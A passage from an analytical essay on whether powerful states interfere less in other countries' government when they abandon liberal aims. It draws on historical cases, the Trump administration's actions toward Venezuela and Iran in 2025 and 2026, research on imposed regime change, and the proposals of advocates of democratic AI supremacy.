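If liberal beliefs make powerful states try to remake other regimes, powerful states with other beliefs should interfere less in how other countries govern themselves. France after 1792, Austria and its allies after 1815, and the Soviet Union after 1945 each dominated a large part of Europe, and only France claimed to have liberal aims. The United States since January 2025 is a more recent test, because its president has renounced remaking other societies but kept most of the means to do it.

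### France from 1792 to 1814

The Convention, revolutionary France's elected assembly, at first promised to help every people that wished to recover its liberty. A month later, it ordered its generals to abolish noble privileges in occupied territory, dismiss the existing authorities and hold elections for new ones. Any people that preferred to keep its prince would be treated as an enemy. In April 1793, after defeats in Belgium, the Convention declared that it would not interfere in the government of other states.

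France set up its main satellite republics after that declaration, including one in the Netherlands in 1795. The Directory, which ruled France from late 1795 to 1799, added others in Italy and Switzerland, while at home it annulled election results it disliked. Napoleon later turned the Dutch republic into a kingdom for his brother Louis and gave other brothers the thrones of Naples, Westphalia and Spain.

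French interference therefore grew as French liberalism faded, which suggests that military success mattered more than ideology. The comparison is imperfect because Napoleon kept parts of the revolutionary programme. He gave Westphalia a constitution in 1807 and told his brother Jérôme, its new king, that nobody who had experienced liberal administration would want to return to Prussian rule. But after defeating the absolute monarchs of Austria and Prussia, he left them on their thrones and took land and money instead. He seems to have cared more about whether rulers obeyed him than how they governed.

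### The Holy Alliance

Austria, Prussia and Russia formed the Holy Alliance in 1815 with a vague promise to rule as Christian brothers. Klemens von Metternich, Austria's foreign minister, wanted a practical common front against revolution. At Troppau in November 1820, the three powers declared that a state would lose its place in the European alliance if a revolution changed its government in a way that threatened other states. They would bring it back into the alliance by force if necessary.

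Austria was the first to act on this doctrine. King Ferdinand of Naples had secretly promised Austria in 1815 not to introduce institutions at odds with its principles in Italy, but army officers later forced him to accept a constitution. Austrian troops restored his absolute power in March 1821 and helped crush a similar revolt in Piedmont the next month. In 1823 France, again a monarchy, restored the Spanish king's absolute power with the approval of the three eastern powers.

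Britain, the most liberal of the great powers, opposed the doctrine and defended non-intervention against the absolute monarchies. Its foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, accepted that Austria might have its own interests to defend in Naples, but denied that the powers had any general right to police other countries' constitutions.

The three monarchies did leave some regimes alone. In 1815 they guaranteed the neutrality of Switzerland, an old republic. When a revolution overthrew the king of France in 1830, they recognised his successor, presumably because a war against France would have been far more dangerous than one against Naples.

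### The Brezhnev Doctrine

In August 1968 the Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, where a reforming Communist leadership had abolished censorship. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, justified the invasion in a speech in Warsaw that November. He argued that if hostile forces tried to turn a socialist country back towards capitalism, this was a problem for every socialist country. Each party could choose its own road, as long as it did not lead away from socialism. Within a year, Moscow had secured a more obedient leadership in Prague. In Afghanistan in 1979, Soviet troops killed a ruler who was himself a communist and installed a rival.

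The Soviet Union defeated Finland in two wars but let it keep its elections and private property so long as it joined no alliance against Moscow. It also withdrew its troops from its zone of Austria in 1955 in return for Austrian neutrality. In both places the Soviet government seems to have cared more about foreign policy than about communism. But in 1968 it invaded Czechoslovakia, even though the leaders there had promised to stay in the Soviet alliance.

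### What the European cases leave open

These cases refute the simple idea that a strong state will leave others alone if it is not liberal. They are weaker evidence against Mearsheimer's amended theory, which holds that any universal creed, including communism, can lead a strong state to interfere. Metternich's belief in monarchy was nearly such a creed, at least within Europe. All these powers also had rivals, so Mearsheimer can argue that they were protecting themselves. Metternich feared that a constitution in Naples would inspire rebels in Austria's Italian provinces, and Brezhnev had similar worries about Poland and East Germany.

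But the same worries would justify a liberal state in toppling dictators, and Mearsheimer lists the fear of subversion among the motives for liberal crusading. If that fear counts as a security motive for Metternich, it should count as one for Americans too. None of the cases involves a dominant state with no view about how its neighbours should govern themselves. The second Trump administration has come closer than any of them to claiming to have no such view.

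### American promises of restraint

Trump set out the new policy in Riyadh on 13 May 2025. In the extracts in the White House's *In Riyadh, President Trump Charts the Course for a Prosperous Future* (2025), he credited the Gulf's success to its own people and mocked the "nation-builders" who had spent trillions on Kabul and Baghdad. He thought too many American presidents had wanted to punish foreign leaders for their sins. He said it was "God's job to sit in judgement" and his own to defend America.

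Rev's transcript *Trump Speaks at Saudi-US Investment Forum* records Trump calling Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman "an incredible man" and announcing $142 billion in Saudi purchases of American arms. Toleration requires an objection to the thing tolerated, and Trump gave no sign of disapproving of absolute monarchy, so this was not quite a speech about toleration. He did disapprove of Iran's rulers, whom he accused of stealing their people's wealth to pay for terror, but he still offered them a new relationship.

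The administration made these themes doctrine in its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), released on 4 December according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. The administration promised good relations with other nations "without imposing on them democratic or other social change" that departs widely from their traditions. It wanted to stop "hectoring" the Gulf monarchies about their form of government, and complained that the United States had spent too long spreading liberal ideology in Africa.

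The strategy makes a principled and a practical argument for restraint. The principled argument, drawn from the Declaration of Independence, is that nations, like people, have equal natural rights, so each is entitled to run its own affairs. A government that believed this would hold back even when interference was easy. The practical argument is that the United States gets more from Middle Eastern rulers by accepting them as they are. The White House weakened the principle by adding that a country with so many interests cannot follow it rigidly. Interventions need only meet a "high bar", and the administration did not specify what would meet it.

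The administration shows less restraint in the Americas and Europe than elsewhere. In the Americas, it announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century warning to European powers to stay out of the hemisphere. The United States would deny outside competitors control of strategic assets there and reward parties and movements that shared its aims. In Europe, the administration proposed "cultivating resistance" to the continent's current course and welcomed the growing influence of "patriotic" parties. It defended the contrast by arguing that it may hold like-minded friends to shared norms, such as free speech, without demanding the same of everyone. Even so, it is odd that a Gulf monarchy can expect less American criticism than Germany's elected government.

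The administration also cut the mildest means of promoting democracy. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83 per cent of the programmes run by USAID, the foreign aid agency. Much of their funding had paid for medicine and food, but some had supported election monitors, independent newspapers and civic groups. In July Rubio told American embassies to stop commenting on the fairness of foreign elections unless a clear American interest required it.

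### What the United States did

The main actions towards foreign governments in 2025 and 2026 do not fit one description:

| Country and date | American action | Reason given | Government removed or threatened? | Democracy an aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, May 2025 | Trump announced an end to sanctions | To give the new government a chance | No | No |
| Iran, June 2025 | Bombed nuclear sites | To stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon | Trump raised regime change, then disowned it within days | No |
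| Brazil, July 2025 | Threatened a 50 per cent tariff | The trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro, online censorship and trade | Pressed to drop a prosecution | Only in the wording |
| Argentina, October 2025 | Tied financial support to President Javier Milei's electoral success | To help an ally's economic programme | No, but voters faced a penalty for choosing the opposition | No |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | Captured President Nicolás Maduro | American drug charges against him | Leader removed, most of the government kept | Later, and without a date |
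| Iran, February 2026 | Attacked with Israel | Nuclear weapons, missiles and support for terrorism | Leader killed, regime still in place | Freedom promised, but no plan for elections |

Syria is the best evidence of restraint. The United States lifted sanctions even though the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had once led a branch of al-Qaeda and had not won an election. An administration that wanted to convert dictatorships or punish old enemies could have kept the sanctions until he won one.

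The United States showed less restraint toward Brazil, using economic pressure on a democracy over a matter that belonged to its courts. Trump told President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in a public letter that Bolsonaro's trial should end immediately, and cited attacks on free elections. Bolsonaro was on trial for plotting to stay in power after losing an election, and Brazil's supreme court convicted him that September.

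### Venezuela after Maduro

According to the AFP report *In Iran attack, Trump seeks what he foreswore -- regime change* (Tandon, 2026), Trump worked with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, and threatened her with violence if she did not cooperate. A president trying to spread liberal democracy would have been expected to bring Venezuela's democratic opposition to power, since Washington had supported it for years.

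Eight months after the capture, Rodríguez said that an election would come only when the country was prepared for it. She was speaking beside the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, who had come to Caracas to sign oil agreements with Chevron and Eni (Guevara, *Delcy Rodríguez Comments on Potential Presidential Elections in Venezuela*, 2026). The opposition leader María Corina Machado's return to Venezuela in the autumn put more pressure on Rodríguez, according to Bloomberg's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026). At the end of October, Rodríguez promised a new electoral authority and foreign observers, while the United States backed talks about a transition in 2027 (Estrategia & Negocios, *Delcy promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero evita fijar una fecha*, 2026). Rubio said that the vote would "ideally" take place in 2027, but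 he guaranteed nothing and named four reforms that had to come first (The Rio Times, *Rubio Eyes Venezuela Election in 2027*, 2026).

Democracy was therefore at most a secondary aim, though it has not vanished. If Venezuelans do vote in 2027, they will not have waited much longer than Dominicans and Grenadians did after the United States invaded their countries, when it had a rival.

### The war with Iran

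On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. By Downes and Monten's definition, the United States had taken part in two regime changes in eight weeks. It had openly attempted four in the 22 years from 1990 to 2011.

Trump's address that night, printed in full in the Associated Press' *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026), is mostly about threats to Americans. He listed attacks by Iran and its allies since 1979, and promised to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. Near the end he told Iranians that the hour of their freedom was at hand and that the government would be theirs to take once the bombing stopped. He never mentioned elections or a constitution. He also said Iran would learn that "no one should challenge the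 strength and might" of the American armed forces, which is close to the motive Butt attributes to Rumsfeld in 2001.

Trump was plainly inviting regime change, but he left Iranians to carry it out, whereas in Iraq the United States occupied the country and tried to build new institutions. He still didn't leave Iran's government entirely to Iranians, because he chose the moment and ordered the bombing. Iran's rulers had killed thousands of protesters in the preceding weeks, so the regime could count as an outlaw state in Rawls's sense. But Trump mentioned those killings in one sentence of a long list, and they don't appear to have been his main reason for the bombing.

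The aims became narrower as the war went on. By June the two governments had a preliminary peace deal, and Sullivan's Reuters review, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026), listed Iran's missiles and nuclear programme among Trump's declared objectives. In November, Iranian hardliners who believed they had already won were demanding better terms, according to Salem's CNN report, *Iran's hardliners see a weakened Trump* (2026). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, an American naval blockade and continuing strikes by both sides in early December.

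### How realists and liberal internationalists read this record

The strategy pleased some realists. Kritik Bakis' *The Common-Sense Realism of the National Security Strategy* welcomes it as a break with ideological ambition and "the comforting illusions of unipolarity". Supporting the strategy does not mean supporting the wars, however, and advocates of restraint have criticised the attack on Iran. Brandan Buck of the Cato Institute told Tandon that Trump was deceiving himself, as his predecessors had, by promising limited action while inviting a long conflict.

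Realism explains Venezuela more easily than Iran, which lies outside the region that Mearsheimer expects the United States to dominate. A realist could still want to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons or dominating the Gulf, but in December 2025 the White House described Iran as "greatly weakened" and its nuclear programme as significantly degraded. Less than three months later, the same administration went to war over the danger from Iran. Mearsheimer could also explain the war through his long-standing argument with Stephen Walt that Israel's American supporters push Middle East policy away from the national interest. That explanation would not depend on liberalism, but it would depend on domestic politics, as his account of liberal hegemony does. Waltz's expectation that a state with surplus power will act erratically better fits the nine months between Riyadh and the bombing.

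James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, who dislikes the strategy, thinks the actions followed from it. In Baer and Acton (2026), he calls the strategy largely coherent, especially if one ignores its claim to favour non-intervention, and says that Maduro's capture seems to be the first step in implementing it. If Acton is right, foreign governments should have paid more attention to the passages on American pre-eminence than to those on sovereignty.

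Liberal internationalists such as Ikenberry see the danger in power that is no longer bound by rules. The Security Council authorised neither the capture of Maduro nor the attack on Iran. But it did not authorise the Kosovo war under Clinton or the invasion of Iraq under Bush either, and both presidents spoke of liberty. The rules were already weak when presidents professed to believe in them. A safer claim for liberal internationalists is that abandoning liberal aims did not bring the restraint that critics of those aims had hoped for.

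### Less liberal but not less interventionist

Since January 2025, the United States has become less liberal abroad, in that it cares less about whether other countries are free, but it has not become less interventionist, which would mean using less coercion against them. It has cut aid to civic groups and kept quiet about rigged elections, but giving that aid and criticizing those elections were not coercive. Over the same period, it seized one head of state and helped to kill another. These actions make Wohlforth's suspicion that any state with so much power would use it look stronger.

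The change has made friendly autocrats safer, because the United States no longer even criticizes them. Hostile autocrats, at least weak ones, are in more danger than they were in the 1990s. Some democracies now face pressure over their courts and elections that they would not have expected from Clinton or Obama. So far, the United States has given up long occupations that try to rebuild a country. Venezuelan officials who kept their posts after January 2026 have reason to value this, since the Americans who occupied Iraq dismissed thousands of members of Saddam's party.

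It is unclear how much one president's record in two years shows about liberalism, especially since liberal ideas have not disappeared from his party. Tandon found that many Republicans responded to the attack on Iran with calls for freedom and democracy that sounded more like Bush than Trump. Trump himself used such language when he addressed Iranians, and his administration invokes free speech against European governments.

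It is also an imperfect test of unipolarity, because the United States now has rivals. The White House describes the American and Chinese economies as "near-peers". The strategy calls for changes to China's subsidies and trading practices, but not to its one-party rule. The United States may be indifferent to how China is governed, or it may be cautious about confronting a nuclear power of that size. Since Mearsheimer thinks that unipolarity ended years ago, an American president who removes foreign leaders for non-liberal reasons need not count against his argument.

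In Venezuela and Iran, however, American forces did not face another great power. China was the largest buyer of both countries' oil but fought for neither. The United States was militarily about as unchecked in both countries as it had been in Iraq in 2003, and its lack of a liberal programme did not protect either government from attack.

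## Why imposed governments usually fail, and whether failure teaches restraint

No other great power stopped the United States from invading Iraq in 2003. Yet American forces left in 2011 without having built the stable democracy that Bush had hoped for. Replacing a government, unlike overthrowing one, requires the cooperation of people whom the invader does not control. If that task is hard enough, it might restrain even a state without rivals.

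### Nationalism and foreign rule

Mearsheimer thinks that nationalism defeats liberal crusades. In the collection by Jervis and colleagues, he writes that liberalism and nationalism can coexist within a country, as they have in the United States for more than two centuries. When they conflict, he expects nationalism to win, because it rests on a more accurate view of human nature. People care about their individual rights, but they care more about their group, so they tend to resist taking orders from a foreign occupier, even one that offers them rights.

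Layne explains how a weak nation can outlast a strong one, drawing on Andrew Mack's study of the French defeats in Indochina and Algeria and the American defeat in Vietnam. Local fighters can hold out longer because they are at home and cannot leave. They don't need to win battles, only to keep fighting until the foreigners tire. Having no rivals does not help the foreign power much here and may even weaken its resolve, since a state that would be safe even if it lost has less reason to continue the war.

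This obstacle protects nations from long foreign rule better than it protects governments from overthrow. The Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan, but Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi died before the American interventions in their countries failed.

Nationalism may also explain less than Mearsheimer believes. If it were the main obstacle, the most united countries should be the hardest to remake, but Downes and Monten find that imposed democracy does better in ethnically and socially homogeneous countries. In Iraq, the American invasion set off a war between Sunni and Shia Iraqis as well as a revolt against the occupiers. Mearsheimer could reasonably reply that sects are groups too, and that his argument is about group loyalty in general. But that changes the explanation, because the fighting then comes partly from divisions within the country, not only from a nation's refusal to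 obey foreigners.

### Leaders with two masters

In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes gives two reasons for the violence that often follows regime change. The first is that the defeated army may fall apart, sending thousands of armed men into the countryside, where they can start an insurgency. The second is that the new leader depends on the foreign state that installed him but must also govern his own people. According to Responsible Statecraft's account of the book, Downes calls this the problem of "competing principals" (a principal is someone on whose behalf another person acts). The leader's people may overthrow him for doing what his patron wants, but he may lose his patron if he does what they want instead.

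In Guatemala, for example, the rulers who took power after the American-backed coup of 1954 reversed a land reform that had given peasants land from large owners, including the American company United Fruit. A later president, Miguel Ydígoras Fuentes, let the CIA train Cuban exiles on Guatemalan soil, which angered many army officers. According to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an extract from an essay by Downes, these resentments contributed to a rebellion in November 1960. The civil war that followed lasted more than thirty years and killed about 200,000 people.

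More than 40 per cent of countries have a civil war within ten years of a foreign-imposed regime change, according to the same essay. Some of these wars are part of the overthrow or the purge that follows. Others begin when groups that have lost power try to regain it, as the Khmer Rouge did after Vietnam drove them from Cambodia's capital in 1979. Downes concludes in his book that regime change increases the risk of civil war, though the percentage alone does not prove this, because outsiders often overthrow governments in countries that are already unstable.

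Downes and O'Rourke report in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* that rivals or rebels later remove nearly half of imposed leaders by force. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2016), they found that regime change damages relations between the intervening state and the target state more often than it improves them.

Downes told CNN that an apparent success can become a long-term failure, and gave Iran as his main example. The shah, whom the United States helped to power in a 1953 coup, fell in 1979, and his successors have been hostile to Washington ever since. But the coup gave the United States a friendly government for a quarter of a century. The officials who ordered it had left office long before the revolution, so even a government that cares only about results may find it easy to ignore the long-term harm.

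### How often democracy follows

The bleakest figures, which Mearsheimer cites from Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, show one stable democracy after more than 35 American interventions, a success rate below 3 per cent. This rate is a poor measure of whether democracy can be imposed, because many of the interventions were not meant to create a democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs argue that democratic governments would rather have a friendly dictator abroad than risk what foreign voters might choose.

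In *Forced to Be Free?*, Downes and Monten tested the effects of regime change more directly by examining seventy cases from the twentieth century. They compared countries that had experienced regime change with similar countries that had not. This comparison matters because a poor country that remains a dictatorship after an invasion might have remained one anyway.

On average, imposed regime change did little to make countries more democratic and did not raise their chances of a lasting transition to democracy. Interventions by democracies did no better than those by dictatorships, and American interventions did no better than those by other democracies. Removing a leader while keeping the old institutions was the least promising method. Holding elections and building new institutions helped only in countries that already had a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and previous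 experience of democracy.

Downes and Monten's results leave some room for optimism about building institutions. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, points out that active efforts to build democracy are associated with success both in a simple comparison and in a statistical model using all 6,618 observations. The evidence weakens when Downes and Monten compare only countries with similar domestic conditions. An association that strong could then appear by chance up to one time in ten even if the efforts had no effect, whereas researchers usually require one in twenty. These efforts may still help, but it is hard to separate the effect of the occupier's work from the advantages the country already had.

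Peceny also thinks the definition of regime change, which requires outsiders to remove a leader, excludes some successes. The United States pressed its ally El Salvador to liberalise during the 1980s without deposing its government, and several countries became democracies after UN peacekeeping missions. But the definition also excludes failures, such as American support for rebels in Angola who lost their war. Peceny suspects a wider list would still be inconclusive. His counterexamples are better evidence for pressing allies and helping countries after civil wars than for invading hostile states.

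### West Germany and Japan

West Germany and Japan are the main reason to think that a conqueror can create a democracy. Downes and Monten attribute these successes partly to American reforms during the occupations and partly to existing conditions in the two countries. Both had industrial economies and little ethnic or linguistic diversity. Germans had elected their governments under the Weimar Republic, and party cabinets had governed Japan for much of the 1920s.

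Germany and Japan had also been intensely nationalist, yet the occupiers faced no serious insurgency. Downes's two mechanisms help explain why. Both countries' armies surrendered and disbanded under Allied control instead of scattering with their weapons. In Japan, the Americans also kept the emperor and governed through Japanese officials, so many people who might have led a resistance had reason to cooperate.

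The Soviet threat made the new leaders' position easier. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, and many of his voters wanted American protection, so he could often satisfy both the voters and the United States. A sole great power might find such cooperation harder to obtain because there is no other great power to protect people from. It could still protect them from a hostile neighbour or their former rulers, but the two best examples of imposed democracy come from a period when the occupier had a rival.

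The successes in Germany, Japan and Italy also came at great cost, in the course of a world war, as a review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, notes. Belgium, France and the Netherlands became democracies again in 1945, but Downes and Monten do not count their liberation as evidence that outsiders can create democracy, because it restored governments that had existed before the German invasion.

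Downes and Monten argue that these successes are hard to repeat because the weak and poor states that are easiest to overthrow are the least likely to become democratic afterwards. A rich, united dictatorship with democratic experience would be a better candidate, but such a country is rare and would often be strong enough to defend itself.

### Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya

In the three best-known regime changes of this century, foreign powers tried a long occupation in Afghanistan, a more intensive one in Iraq and almost none in Libya.

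| Country | Foreign role after the overthrow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2001 | Troops and aid for twenty years | The Taliban returned to power in 2021 |
| Iraq, 2003 | Occupation and new institutions | Elections continued, but civil war followed the invasion |
| Libya, 2011 | No occupation | Civil war and rival governments |

In *The Trouble With Regime Change*, Haass (2026) concludes that the United States permanently ended Saddam's regime but that the result did not justify the lives and money lost. Downes and Monten estimate about 4,500 American military deaths, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilian deaths and over $4.5 trillion in costs. A decade after the invasion, they judged Iraq barely more democratic than before.

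These cases cast doubt on the idea that the Americans only needed to try harder. They tried hardest in Iraq, which has kept holding elections, so effort may have made some difference. But Afghanistan's government fell despite twenty years of American involvement. Libya's collapse suggests that leaving quickly is no solution either, though the three countries' histories are too different for us to tell which plan would have been best.

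### What American leaders learned

Failure can lead a government to stop intervening, to plan the next intervention better or to choose a cheaper method. None of these requires it to respect another people's right to choose its own government. Mearsheimer's advice against expansion rests on the prediction that it will fail. His advice, like Mill's argument that freedom won by foreigners does not last, loses force if interventions succeed more often.

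In March 2021, President Joe Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, promised not to promote democracy through costly military interventions or by overthrowing authoritarian governments. Tandon (2021) quotes his reason: "However well intentioned, they haven’t worked". According to Shafaq News' *US democracy was “fragile”, U.S.’s Blinken* (2021), Blinken also said that these interventions had given democracy promotion a bad name and lost the confidence of Americans. These reasons all concern results, and he did not say that the United States had lacked the right to act.

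Politicians' public reasons may understate their principles. Someone who thinks that invading a dictatorship is wrong might object to its cost, because that argument also persuades people who think invading is right. But other leaders plainly drew a lesson about how to intervene. Barack Obama said in 2016 that his worst mistake was probably failing to plan for the aftermath in Libya, though he maintained that intervening had been right. Bolton (2026), in *When Regimes Must Change*, likewise treats regime change as a useful tool that needs careful planning.

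Even opponents of regime change often accept its aims. A Cato Institute review of the research recommends that American leaders who want to spread liberal democracy find ways to do so without force. That advice would protect other countries from invasion, but it leaves open whether outsiders should try to change their governments at all.

Trump's criticism in Riyadh came a little closer to a principle. In a passage that Downes and O'Rourke quote, he accused interventionists of meddling in complex societies they did not understand. Walzer also cites foreigners' ignorance as a reason for restraint, but unlike Trump, he explains why even a state that understood a society perfectly should leave it alone. Less than eight months after the speech, American forces captured Maduro.

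The operation in Venezuela suggests that the administration may have learned from Iraq how to intervene with a smaller commitment. An essay in Foreign Affairs calls it "very odd" that the United States let Maduro's coercive apparatus survive after condemning its abuses for years. The decision makes more sense if Washington wanted to avoid the army's collapse and an insurgency. But keeping the apparatus does not solve the problem of competing principals, because Delcy Rodríguez still has to satisfy both Washington and the Venezuelans who keep her in power.

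Venezuela was also a better candidate for democracy than Iraq had been. It had decades of experience with competitive elections, and Downes and O'Rourke report that the opposition's candidate won more than twice as many votes as Maduro in 2024. But they warned that about a third of the population remained loyal to Maduro, including the people who controlled the security forces. The United States left those people in place, which reduced the risk of war but meant they could obstruct a democratic government.

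Before Maduro's capture, Downes and O'Rourke wrote that the United States had never removed a foreign leader through air power alone, and that heads of state were difficult to track. The attack on Iran showed that air strikes could now kill a head of state, although his regime survived. If removing leaders becomes easier while rebuilding countries remains hard, a government that has learned only to avoid occupations may assassinate or capture more leaders instead of showing restraint.

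### What American voters learned

American voters had become wary of regime change before these operations. A YouGov poll in September 2025, which Downes and O'Rourke cite, found that 62 per cent opposed invading Venezuela and 53 per cent opposed using force to overthrow Maduro. On sending navy ships to the area, 38 per cent disapproved and 36 per cent approved. Opposition rose with the likely losses, which suggests prudence, but a voter who cared about Venezuelan independence would also object more to an invasion than to ships offshore.

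Opinion on the Iran war was more evenly divided at first. One early poll, the most favourable to Trump, found the country roughly split, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Americans Are Skeptical About Operation Epic Fury*. By June, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Iran War*, most voters did not consider the war a success, and only 35 per cent had wanted it to continue until the Iranian regime fell. In October, Dominican Republic Post's *Most Americans say US-Israel war on Iran not worth fighting* (2026) reported that about 70 per cent thought it had not been worth fighting, five points more than in July.

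The polls used different questions, so they do not measure exactly how many people changed their minds, but the increase since July does suggest that the war's progress mattered. Asking whether a war was "worth fighting" invites people to weigh its gains against its losses. A voter who thinks Iranians should choose their own rulers could answer no, and so could one who would have supported a quick victory. A better question would be whether the United States should replace a foreign dictatorship if success were certain and nobody would die.

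Voters can punish a president for a failed intervention, but often too late to prevent it. Downes, in the essay reposted on Artepolitica, notes that Bush won re-election in 2004 even after his promise of a cheap and easy war had proved false. His party lost Congress two years later. Trump made the failures in Iraq and Libya a campaign theme in 2016, according to The Spectator Australia (2025). RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) reports that, a decade later, his own war contributed to the Republicans' loss of both chambers of Congress.

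A later success can also weaken the lesson. After the defeat in Vietnam, Americans were reluctant to fight large wars abroad, but in 1991 George H. W. Bush declared that victory over Iraq had ended this "Vietnam syndrome". A government with better intelligence, new weapons or AI could likewise decide that past failures no longer apply. Even old successes can encourage another attempt. Shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush reminded an audience that many people had once thought Germany and Japan incapable of sustaining democracy.

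## What advocates of democratic AI supremacy propose for other regimes

American leaders turned against long occupations mainly because the occupations failed. Some people in the AI industry expect AI to make states so powerful that past failures will be a poor guide, and they want democracies to gain that power before dictatorships do. AI supremacy is a lead in AI large enough to let a state overpower or outmanoeuvre every other state. Advocates of democratic AI supremacy have written more about how to win it than about what should happen to the governments that lose, and they disagree considerably about the second question.

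### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading American AI company. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear lead in AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, develop more powerful models quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries.

The coalition would then use what Amodei calls a stick, military superiority, and a carrot, a share of AI's benefits for countries that support its "strategy to promote democracy". He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off if they stopped competing and took the benefits.

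On a literal reading, this bargain requires an autocracy to stop competing with democracies, so a dictator could accept it and stay in office. But Amodei also hopes that autocracies will change from within. He thinks democracies with superior AI could "win the information war" by offering people in autocracies information and AI services that their governments are technically unable to block or monitor. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He also expects better health and education to reduce support for authoritarian leaders. All this would happen gradually, and he doubts that democracies would need to spread their own propaganda.

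Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand and Fukuyama's hopes come true. Mearsheimer thinks that losing its last rival in 1991 freed the United States to try to turn other countries into liberal democracies. His theory has only that one case. An eternal 1991 would be a second, and no rising power would end it.

Amodei acknowledges that American policymakers expected trade to liberalise China and that this "very much didn't happen". His own plan also relies partly on prosperity, but adds channels of information that Beijing could not block. This makes it more intrusive than trade, which Chinese leaders were free to refuse. Chinese citizens could still ignore these channels, so giving them uncensored news looks more like persuasion than coercion. But an AI that coaches people in overthrowing their government is closer to broadcasts meant to stir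 up revolt, which Kunig counts as subversion.

Amodei invokes self-determination in the same essay when discussing economic growth. He suggests that AI "finance ministers and central bankers" could help poor countries catch up, and asks how their governments might come to adopt such systems while keeping the right to decide for themselves. Elsewhere he rejects coercing people who refuse AI's benefits, as some people refuse vaccines. Neither passage is about dictatorships, but if a government may turn down an AI finance minister, it could claim the same right to turn down AI services for its citizens. Amodei might answer that self-determination belongs to peoples, and that a people living under censorship has not had a fair chance to exercise it. He does not say whether he means the self-determination of governments or of peoples.

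### What Amodei added in 2026

Amodei is harsher on autocracies in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. He asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of AI systems each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and fears what a dictator could do with it. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but AI systems might not refuse.

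If Amodei is right about this, Walzer's argument that a regime needs some popular support because its soldiers and police come from the people is weaker. A regime with automated police could last without that support. Foreigners would then have less reason to presume that a government that survives suits its people.

Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Such covert action could range from sabotaging a surveillance system to sponsoring a coup, and he does not specify how far it should go. He adds that a democratic coalition with a large enough lead could contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI.

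He also wants an international taboo against the worst uses of AI, and would treat some cases of mass surveillance, mass propaganda and attacks with autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. He describes an "even stronger version" of this position, in which autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once AI is powerful enough. He raises this view without quite adopting it, and compares autocracy to feudalism, which he says became unworkable with the industrial revolution. The comparison leaves open who would end autocracy. Economic change gradually weakened feudalism in some places, but French generals abolished noble privileges by decree in the territory they occupied after 1792.

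The taboo would condemn particular acts. Rawls's Kazanistan could easily respect it, since the state has no need to spy on its people or brainwash them. The stronger version would condemn a form of government, so Kazanistan might become unacceptable simply because its rulers do not answer to voters. This position is closer to Tesón and Tan than to Rawls, although calling a regime unacceptable is not the same as calling for its overthrow.

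Amodei wants to restrain democracies too. He says they should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and urges great caution with autonomous weapons and with AI that advises on strategy. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he considers the same tools legitimate against autocratic adversaries. This slightly overstates his view, because his taboo on some attacks with autonomous weapons would presumably bind democracies too. But the limits he describes in detail mostly protect a democracy's own citizens, so they offer little reassurance to foreign governments.

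He is more accommodating in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He describes the coalition as cooperation among sovereign states, with each "retaining full authority over its own affairs", and would admit countries that are not natural allies if they met its standards. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards, such as making autonomous weapons answerable to courts or legislatures. He does not list elections among the conditions, so a monarchy that gave up mass surveillance might qualify. The 2024 bargain, by contrast, required support for promoting democracy.

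Countries outside the coalition would get no such assurance. Amodei wants the disadvantages of staying out to be clear, and hopes to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression. His conditions for joining, like the European Union's, are not coercive in the usual legal sense, but a country could lose far more by staying out of his coalition than by staying out of the EU. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War, and a government that believed this would find it hard to refuse to join.

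Anthropic is more cautious about other regimes than its chief executive is. Its *2028* (2026), published in May, calls for an American AI lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which the company expects would give the United States leverage over Beijing on trade, strategic competition and AI governance. It also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. Anthropic hopes that American leadership will make it harder for authoritarian states to violate rights with AI, but it does not call for a new government in China.

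### Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a more explicit promise to rival governments. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that the United States must develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) before China does. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American advantage in weapons over Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted 100 hours and 292 coalition soldiers died. He expects that a country with such a lead could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

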